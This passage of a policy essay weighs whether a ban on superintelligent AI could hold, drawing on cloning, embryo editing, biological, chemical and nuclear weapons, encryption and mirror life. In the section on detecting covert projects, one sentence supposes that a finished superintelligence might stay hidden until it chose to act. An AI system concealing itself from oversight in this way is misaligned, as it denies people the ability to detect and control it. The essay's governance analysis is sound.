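Britain has less to lose, and some supporters of a ban want it to go first. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He thinks no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but its American parent company could move the work abroad. The law would therefore serve mainly as an example,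 and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign that it would follow.

Members of the House of Lords disagreed about whether companies and rival states would comply with a moratorium on superhuman AI research in a debate on 29 January 2026. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but thought Trump's government would be more likely to obstruct it than to join. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Strasburger agreed that it would be even harder to enforce than to negotiate, but called a moratorium with binding international rules the only hope.

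Countries without leading AI companies have some influence. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements, and to require a halt to AI that improves itself. If enough large markets did this together, a developer might lose more from exclusion than it gained from the forbidden work. This would pressure companies that depend on foreign customers but have little effect on a secret government-funded project.

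The charge of disarmament is much weaker against a treaty that binds both the United States and China, because each would keep its position relative to the other. Even if the two governments did not enforce the halt elsewhere at first, they would have time to bring in other countries, since Scher and colleagues expect another developer to take a couple of years to catch up. They could offer chips to countries that joined and threaten to cut off those that refused.

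Browne and Trump disagree more about whether anyone could control a superintelligence than about inspections or penalties. If Washington and Beijing both accepted Browne's view that no one could, each would have a selfish reason to comply, and the treaty would mainly have to reassure each government that the other was complying. If either government took Trump's view, the other would have to rely on deterrence, which is difficult against a nuclear power.

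## What the restrictions on human cloning show

Defenders of a ban can point to human cloning, which people have apparently left alone for decades. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) lists it first among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop, or to stop advancing, and argues that people could make the same choice about superhuman AI. The comparison is useful because scientists kept working legally on closely related techniques, as they would under a narrow ban on superintelligence.

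### Cloning for birth and cloning for research

Nearly all of an animal's DNA is in the nucleus of each of its cells. To clone an animal, scientists take the nucleus out of an egg, replace it with the nucleus of one of the animal's body cells, and use chemicals or electricity to make the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. This is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. If the embryo survives for several days, they can place it in the uterus of a surrogate mother. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. The team failed about 250 times before it succeeded.

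Most cloning attempts fail because a body cell has switched off the genes it doesn't use, and an embryo needs many of them. Greshko (2018), in *Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?*, compares the cell's DNA to a choose-your-own-adventure book in which someone has glued together the pages of every plot but one. Scientists have to switch the genes back on, and the chemical treatment that does this differs between species.

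Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, begins in the same way but never involves a pregnancy. When the embryo has about a hundred cells, scientists extract the inner ones and grow them into embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. They hoped that tissue with a patient's own DNA would not provoke the patient's immune system. Research cloning is a clear case of adjacent research because it shares its first steps with reproductive cloning, so a laboratory that perfects it has solved much of the problem of reproductive cloning.

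### The laws after Dolly

Governments acted quickly once they learned about Dolly in February 1997. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a protocol against cloning human beings for signature in January 1998, and it came into force in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that have ratified the protocol and nine, including France and Italy, that have only signed it. When it signed, the Netherlands declared that "human being" meant only someone who had been born, which left room for research on embryos.

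Britain, Germany and Russia never signed, but all three have their own bans on reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. It counts about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of all countries. Some others rely on weaker rules. China had no statute on cloning in 2004, but its ministerial regulations prohibited reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of national laws.

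The United States has no federal law against human cloning, only limits on federal funding. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws lists seven states that ban both kinds of cloning and ten that ban only the reproductive kind. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed authority over reproductive cloning. It told research institutions in a letter that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. The New Atlantis' *Part Four* notes that the letter led to no further action.

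A worldwide treaty failed even though no government defended reproductive cloning. Countries began discussing one at the United Nations in 2001. The US government wanted to prohibit research cloning too, while Britain and others wanted to leave that decision to each country. The negotiators gave up on a treaty in November 2004 and settled for a declaration with no legal force. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). In it, the Assembly asked countries to ban every kind of human cloning that conflicts with human dignity and "the protection of human life", but delegates disagreed about whether this covered research cloning.

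China, India, France and Britain voted against the declaration, though all four said they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's representative complained that others had "hijacked" an initiative that began with unanimous support. The negotiators could probably have had a binding narrow ban if they had not tied it to a wider one. This is a difficulty for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has to restrict a wide range of AI research to be effective. But the Americans also had a practical point, since a treaty that allowed research cloning would have let scientists keep improving the technique used for reproductive cloning.

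### The research that continued

For years, human embryos cloned for research divided a few times and died. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed to have grown stem cells from cloned human embryos, but by the end of 2005 investigators had exposed the work as a fraud. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts to clone primates, and in 2007 it obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos.

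The same team succeeded with human cells six years later. Tachibana, Amato and colleagues (2013), in *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, traced the earlier failures to two causes. Human eggs had exited too early from meiosis, the type of cell division that halves their chromosomes, and scientists had not activated them well enough. Adding caffeine to the fluid around the eggs helped. In 2014 the team repeated the result with cells from adults, and other laboratories soon did the same. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy.

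In January 2018 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two long-tailed macaques, the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. The team had added a chemical and an enzyme that help reactivate silenced genes. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that the team transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates, six of which became pregnant. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 22 of 42 surrogates became pregnant, according to HealthDay's *Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Feasible in Monkeys*, but only two infants were born and both soon died. GeekWire reports that the team transferred 260 embryos in total, so 181 were made from adult cells.

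Two later studies came from the same institute. In *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) cloned a macaque in which they had disabled a gene that helps control the body's daily rhythm. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with rhesus monkeys, a species widely used in medical research.

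| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2, both healthy |
| Macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2, both died within hours |
| Gene-edited macaques, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1, died within a day |
| Rhesus monkey, new method, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1, healthy after two years |

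The new method addressed a fault in the placenta. Liao and colleagues found that the placentas of cloned monkeys were unusually thick and that some contained calcium deposits. They therefore took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, and put them inside the outer shell of an embryo produced by ordinary fertilisation, which forms most of the placenta. They began with 113 cloned embryos and ended with 11 rebuilt ones, and the 11 transfers led to one birth. That result is compatible with a true success rate per transfer from 0.2% to 41%, so it is too early to say how much the method helps.

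Mu-ming Poo, who directed the Shanghai institute, said in 2018 that the technical barrier to cloning primates, "including humans", had been broken. He added that his team did not intend to clone people. It wanted genetically identical monkeys to make drug test results more consistent. Legal research with an ordinary medical purpose had brought a forbidden result closer, as opponents of a ban predict.

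Human cloning is still not very close. Even the most successful of the three macaque experiments took about 40 embryos and ten surrogates for each live birth. Copying a living adult would require adult cells, and the macaque experiment that used them produced no survivors. A human project with the same success rate would need dozens of women to carry embryos, and most of those who became pregnant would miscarry.

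### Why nobody is known to have cloned a person

In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, found no credible evidence that anyone had produced a cloned baby or even tried since human embryo cloning became possible in 2013. No credible report has appeared since. Earlier, the doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos had said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither ever announced a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement called the Raëlians, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and claimed 14 by 2004, but it never allowed an independent DNA test. A clone looks like any other child, so a secret birth remains possible.

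Greely considered several explanations for this restraint and concluded, "I wish I knew." Legal bans don't explain the timing. People announced plans to clone humans around 2000, when many bans were already in place, and later stopped announcing them although the laws had hardly changed. Many countries have never banned cloning. When the FDA stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, the company moved to the Bahamas.

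The difficulty of cloning is enough to explain why nobody cloned a human in the early years. Before 2013 nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive long enough to derive stem cells from it, and before 2018 nobody had used the technique to produce a live monkey. For most of the almost thirty years of restraint that Aguirre cites, people were therefore refraining from something they could not do.

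Since then, poor safety and professional taboo have probably both discouraged human cloning. Every scientist whom Greshko interviewed in 2018 called it unnecessary and irresponsible. Their opinion matters because few people have the skill to do it. The 2018 study's lead author practised the transfer for three years, and in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the First Monkey Clones* (2018), Poo says that not everybody can do it quickly and precisely enough. A billionaire who wanted a clone would have to recruit one of these specialists, who would risk their career for a project that would probably end in miscarriages and dead infants.

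Demand for human cloning also seems weak. Companies that clone pets, livestock and polo ponies serve only modest markets, and most people who want children have easier ways to have them. Greely doubts that demand has vanished, though, and mentions parents who have lost a child and egocentric billionaires, whose number has grown.

Research cloning lost much of its purpose when scientists found a substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which behave much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. The method requires no eggs or embryos. When Mitalipov's team published its result, the stem-cell researcher Miodrag Stojkovic was most surprised that anyone still did such work "in the era of iPS cells", according to Nature's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by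 Cloning* (2013). Interest in cloning human embryos therefore faded without a worldwide ban. Work on other primates continued, and *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* (2025) reported stem cells from cloned marmoset embryos.

The most plausible explanation for the restraint on human cloning is that cloning people is difficult and dangerous, few people want it, and the taboo is enough to deter the specialists who might otherwise try. The laws support the taboo but would probably not be enough by themselves. If this is right, the restraint has never been tested by strong demand.

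### Embryo editing as a test

Editing the genes of embryos is a better test than cloning of whether a taboo holds under pressure, because many parents would like to spare their children an inherited disease. The usual tool is CRISPR, which scientists proposed in 2012 as a way to edit DNA at a chosen place. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

The rules against such editing were at least as broad as those against cloning. The Council of Europe's main convention on biomedicine, which 31 countries have ratified, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) describes a survey in which 96 of 106 countries had a relevant law, guideline or other policy.

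The taboo nevertheless lasted only six years after the proposal to use CRISPR. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third edited child was born some months later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019. The world learned of the experiment only after the twins' birth, so the punishment could only deter others. Greely thinks the sentence may have discouraged some ambitious scientists, or at least made them more careful about where they work.

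No further births are publicly known, but companies have begun to prepare for them. In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering whether to develop embryo editing for use in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). Bootstrap Bio closed late that year. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between the founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company is still testing its technology in the laboratory and hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks.

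The wealthy backers of the start-ups have gone ahead with these plans despite opposition from much of the profession. Three scientific and industry organisations for cell and gene therapy have called for a ten-year worldwide ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue for a delay of at least ten years, because the medical need is small, the safety unproven and the ethical questions unresolved.

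Embryo editing has attracted a known violator and several companies, while cloning now seems to attract neither, probably partly because there is more demand for editing. Editing is also much easier. He Jiankui could start with embryos from ordinary fertility treatment, whereas a cloner has to make embryos that usually die. But demand for superintelligence is more like demand for editing than demand for cloning. Aguirre's list of abandoned technologies also includes "human germ-line engineering", the field in which He Jiankui broke the taboo.

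### The argument from cloning

Put as an argument, the comparison with cloning has four premises.

1. Legal research has made human cloning more feasible.
2. Most governments and scientists have rejected cloning people, but have let much of the related research continue.
3. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.
4. Superintelligence is like human cloning in the ways that made this restraint possible.

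Conclusion: a narrow ban on superintelligence could hold while related technology advances.

The evidence supports the first three premises, with the reservation that a secret birth might go unnoticed. The fourth is much less secure.

Cloning gives a violator very little advantage. If one country cloned a thousand people, its rivals would lose neither wealth nor security. Sceptics of the comparison point out that governments treat AI engineers as a strategic resource but have never treated cloners that way. In the earlier model of a covert project, deterring a project worth 60 took a penalty of 540 if others had a 10% chance of detecting it. At the same chance of detection, a penalty of 9 deters a project worth 1. Weak and patchy laws may therefore stop cloning but fail to stop a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

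The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence offers no advantage, because nobody can use its power if it kills everyone. A leader who believed this would have even less reason to build a superintelligence than to clone a person. But the dangers of cloning are easier to demonstrate, because the deaths of cloned monkeys are on public record and nobody can safely produce similar evidence about superintelligence.

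With present methods, a project to build superintelligence would be easier to detect than human cloning. A cloning project could fit inside a fertility clinic, and only a DNA test would reveal that the child was a clone. A superintelligence project would need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. If people have refrained from cloning even though inspectors would struggle to find it, easier detection might make up for some of the stronger temptation to build superintelligence. Detection would lose this advantage if better algorithms or stolen models let a small group do the work. A completed superintelligence might also stay hidden until its makers, or the system itself, chose to act.

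Human cloning and superintelligence differ most in the harm that a single violation could do. A ban on superintelligence may not survive its first successful violation. Cloning could cause serious health problems for the child and would put the surrogates at risk, but it would barely affect the rest of the world. The taboo against editing embryos for pregnancies survived He Jiankui's experiment. Other scientists condemned him, a court imprisoned him, and most of the profession still opposes the practice.

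This difference also limits what the good record of cloning can prove. Suppose violations occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in nine years, roughly the time since the birth of the first macaques, is

e^(−9r).

If *r* is one-third, the chance of nine years without a violation is 5%. By the usual statistical standard, such a record cannot rule out an average of one violation every three years. Even if the true rate were one every thirty years, a thirty-year ban would have a 63% chance of at least one violation. A rate that low might be an excellent result for a ban on cloning but still be disastrous for one on superintelligence.

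Cloning one person would also do little to speed up further cloning. A cloned child could not help clone anyone else until adulthood, and even then would have no particular ability to do so. The first birth might encourage imitators, but they would still need eggs, surrogates and skilled staff. By contrast, an AI system that was good at AI research could immediately start improving its successors.

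Research adjacent to human cloning has advanced much more slowly than research adjacent to superhuman AI. Liao and colleagues report that conventional cloning still produces live births from only 1% to 3% of embryos in most mammals, almost three decades after Dolly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen about threefold a year, and others estimate a faster decline. Cloning therefore shows that a narrow ban can coexist with slow progress in the surrounding field, but it provides little evidence about whether such a ban can survive fast progress.

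Governments also prohibited human cloning before anyone could do it, so no large industry had grown up around it and no scientist had to give up an established career. The companies trying to build superintelligence already employ thousands of researchers and spend billions of dollars. A taboo might still help, since a violator would need to recruit experts, as with cloning, but researchers would have to give up work that now brings them wealth and prestige.

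Aguirre's example is a good answer to the view that people inevitably do whatever technology allows. It doesn't refute Vinge's more limited claim about advances with compelling economic, military or artistic advantages, because human cloning has no obvious advantage of that kind. Defenders of a ban need cases in which countries gave up something that they, or their rivals, badly wanted.

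## What other restricted technologies show

Human cloning was easy to give up because violators had little to gain. Governments have also tried to restrict weapons and software that many people badly wanted, with results ranging from decades of partial success to failure within ten years. Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and strong encryption differ in how much violators gain, how easily they can hide, and whether they need scarce materials. Mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made, tests whether people can hold back from a technology before it exists.

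### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Countries began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may still grow dangerous bacteria to make vaccines, and they remained free to pursue genetic engineering, which scientists were inventing at the time. The convention set up no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

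The Soviet Union signed the convention but violated it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. The programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world, and ran until President Boris Yeltsin ended it in 1992. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A secret decree of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology, and another in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

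The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did the most to persuade the leadership, seems to have wanted the weapons partly to pay for the science. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He supposedly said that the Communist Party would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas cannot confirm the quotation. Scientists here pursued the forbidden work to support the adjacent research, the reverse of what opponents of a ban usually fear.

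Soviet officials also distrusted the American decision of November 1969 to give up biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation the former weapons laboratories that it was turning over to cancer research. The delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were continuing in secret. Senior intelligence officers probably knew this was false, but they may not have told decision-makers. The halt was genuine and open, but it did not reassure the Soviet Union, whose generals and scientists had reasons to doubt it.

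Outsiders got one large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, also from the Federation, reports that Russia later went back to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed.

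This record weakens the case for relying on insiders to expose a covert AI project. An earlier example assumed that each member of a project had a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. If roughly 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme and Pasechnik was the first to expose it in 17 years, there was one exposure in 510,000 person-years, or a yearly chance of about 0.0002% per person. At that rate, a secret laboratory with 1,000 staff would have a 0.2% chance of exposure each year. The rate should be higher in a more open country, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad and most of the staff knew little about the programme's purpose.

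The convention still has no inspectors. Its members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, after a 21-year deadlock. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 negotiators had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5% of their draft text. But the part on verification mostly concerns what later discussions might cover. The negotiators have one more session, in December 2026, before their mandate ends.

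The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors much more power. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher suggests this as a model for international search warrants in AI, but notes that no member has ever demanded one. Routine inspections have achieved more. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and even then no government demanded a challenge inspection. A government that demands one may reveal its intelligence sources, be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and face a similar demand in return. An AI treaty could avoid some of this reluctance by making surprise inspections routine.

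### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for a ban, although the main treaty does not ban them everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. Those members may have civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and more than 400 power reactors operate in about 30 countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits diplomatic agreements with limiting, but not entirely preventing, the spread of the weapons.

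Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb requires either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5%, and weapons about 90%. Raising the concentration takes many centrifuges, and inspectors regard 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. It also says that onerous regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry, so restrictions on nuclear technology have also harmed its peaceful uses.

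Making civilian reactor fuel nonetheless involves most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3%. About 143 of those units, or three-quarters, go into reaching 4%, a normal concentration for reactor fuel. Nuclear controls have therefore had to allow a civilian technology that is much closer to the forbidden product than its uses suggest. They rely on measurements of the material itself, whatever its owner says it is for.

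Some countries still developed nuclear weapons. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not forbid their weapons.

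Violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were discovered in several ways. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but discovered the extent of its secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 showed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning before the test but could not agree on a response strong enough to stop North Korea.

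### Strong encryption

The American attempt to restrict strong encryption failed much faster. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it within the country, but companies generally needed a special licence to export mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

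In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The program's spread was public knowledge, but no one could recall the copies. Supporters also printed its source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

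Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. From 1992, PGP used a cipher with 128-bit keys that James Massey and Xuejia Lai had designed in Switzerland. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that export controls gave business to foreign competitors without keeping encryption from anyone. The growth of online banking and shopping strengthened their case, because customers needed the same protection that the government wanted to limit.

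Faster computers made the 40-bit limit harder to defend. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. The US government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

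The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products, since American companies sold weakened versions abroad for most of the decade. That delay may have helped the intelligence agencies a great deal, but it also left a security weakness that outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick them into using them.

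### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Its parts would fit one another, but immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it.

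In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium could cause unstoppable infections and irreversible ecological damage. Their accompanying technical report concluded that nobody should develop one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of the group had previously worked on creating mirror life. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. Early enthusiasts had expected mirror life to be safe because it would not interact with other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, but the group now feared it for much the same reason.

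Scientists and funders responded quickly, but mostly with voluntary measures. In 2025 a major biotechnology conference issued a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Several American funders refused to pay for attempts to make it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had still not imposed a moratorium.

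On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, and according to a footnote, stopping all American organisations would take further legislation. Purely computational work also remains legal in most cases.

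Meanwhile, related research continues because mirror molecules are useful. The body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that further progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, allowing a wider range of people to attempt it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that a mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away.

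Scientists disagree about which steps toward mirror life to forbid. They mainly dispute whether to allow work on a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. Natural ribosomes contain more than 50 proteins and long strands of RNA, and nobody can yet make an artificial one that works well enough for a cell. A mirror ribosome would make useful molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome", since even a small violation would then put the world at risk. The same reasoning counts against a ban on superintelligence that forbids only the last step.

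One proposal would let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but not pieces approaching the length of a genome. Like a cap on FLOP, this would restrict a measurable input. It would also hurt some harmless users. The UK government notes that rules on long sequences would affect research into mirror DNA as a way to store data, which could be more durable.

Nobody has yet been caught violating these restrictions, but it isn't clear how anyone would detect a violation. The scientists behind the 2024 warning believe that no one is now trying to create mirror bacteria, whereas WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards them. The disagreement may be about whether work on the components counts as work towards mirror bacteria. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical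 test for mirror organisms, which might help after a release but would not reveal a laboratory's plans.

Some scientists also dispute the danger. The biochemist David Perrin argues that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. Researchers have still held back because of a danger nobody has demonstrated, which is encouraging for a ban on superintelligence. But so far they have given up only something they could not yet make and that would have earned them little.

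### The cases compared

The entries below are judgements about each technology as a whole.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Advantage to a violator | Visibility | Civilian usefulness | Help from adjacent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weak | Uncertain | Low | None, but biotechnology is very useful | Large |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong and lasting | Large | Fairly high | Almost none, but nuclear power is useful | Large |
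| Strong encryption | None | Moderate | High once published | Very high | Very large |
| Mirror life | Strong at present | Small | Probably low | Small, but mirror molecules are useful | Growing |
| Superintelligence | Strong at present, but weakening | Very large if controllable | High for large training runs, low for small experiments | Very high for systems just short of it | Very large |

Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons today because frontier training depends on scarce chips, much as a bomb depends on uranium. But physics sets a practical minimum on the uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen threefold a year, by the best-known estimate. If the uranium requirement had fallen that fast, 25 kilograms would have shrunk to less than half a gram in ten years, and inspectors could not have kept track of it. Research restrictions would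 slow the fall in compute requirements, but nuclear inspectors never had to rely on such restrictions.

Violating a ban on superintelligence could bring a greater advantage than nuclear weapons do, because a country that controlled a superintelligence might dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. If nobody could control it, the violator would gain nothing, as with mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment observes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefits. Governments can therefore agree about mirror bacteria without first settling who would win a race, but they disagree about who would win a race to superintelligence.

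Superintelligence research falls between nuclear and biological weapons work in how easy it is to detect. A large training site is at least as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, but a few researchers with eight chips are as hard to find as a small biology laboratory. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, and the Soviet biological weapons programme hid a much larger workforce.

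AI most resembles encryption in its usefulness to civilians. A hospital has no use for a nuclear bomb, and a power company can run a reactor without owning one. But AI customers pay for the same general abilities that make a system dangerous, so a ban would face powerful domestic opponents, as encryption controls did once business moved online. AI differs from encryption in that no one can now train a frontier model on ordinary computers, whereas foreigners could write strong encryption on them in the 1990s.

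Adjacent research helps superintelligence more than it helps the other technologies because AI systems, unlike uranium centrifuges, can do part of the research themselves. A finished AI model can also be copied, like the encryption software PGP. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A ban on superintelligence might therefore start out like nuclear controls and end up like encryption controls if training became cheap or someone published a model that could do the remaining research.

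### Forgotten restraint and false restraint

Four cases are a small sample, and any list made from memory may overrepresent famous failures. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argued in 2022 that people remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but rarely remember weapons that never got past the design stage. He collected dozens of cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable.

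Maas gives examples of weapons that countries gave up or never built. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon with a yield of ten billion tonnes of TNT, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, even though an attempted treaty against them had failed. By Maas's count, countries considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and roughly 70% of these stopped before producing a weapon. Ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs.

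Maas thinks the true number of such decisions is probably higher, because governments keep many of them secret and some leave no record. He also thinks historians can misread restraint, because once a country has given up a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked. If he is right, Vinge's claim that someone always builds whatever offers a compelling advantage rests partly on a biased view of history.

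Lists of technological restraint can mistakenly include technologies that people abandoned because they had little use. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which the United States cancelled in 1961 after 15 years and about $1 billion. President Kennedy said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. Long-range missiles could already do much of its job. Maas also includes Project West Ford, which put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but not as well as communications satellites. Neither case shows that a country will give up a technology it needs.

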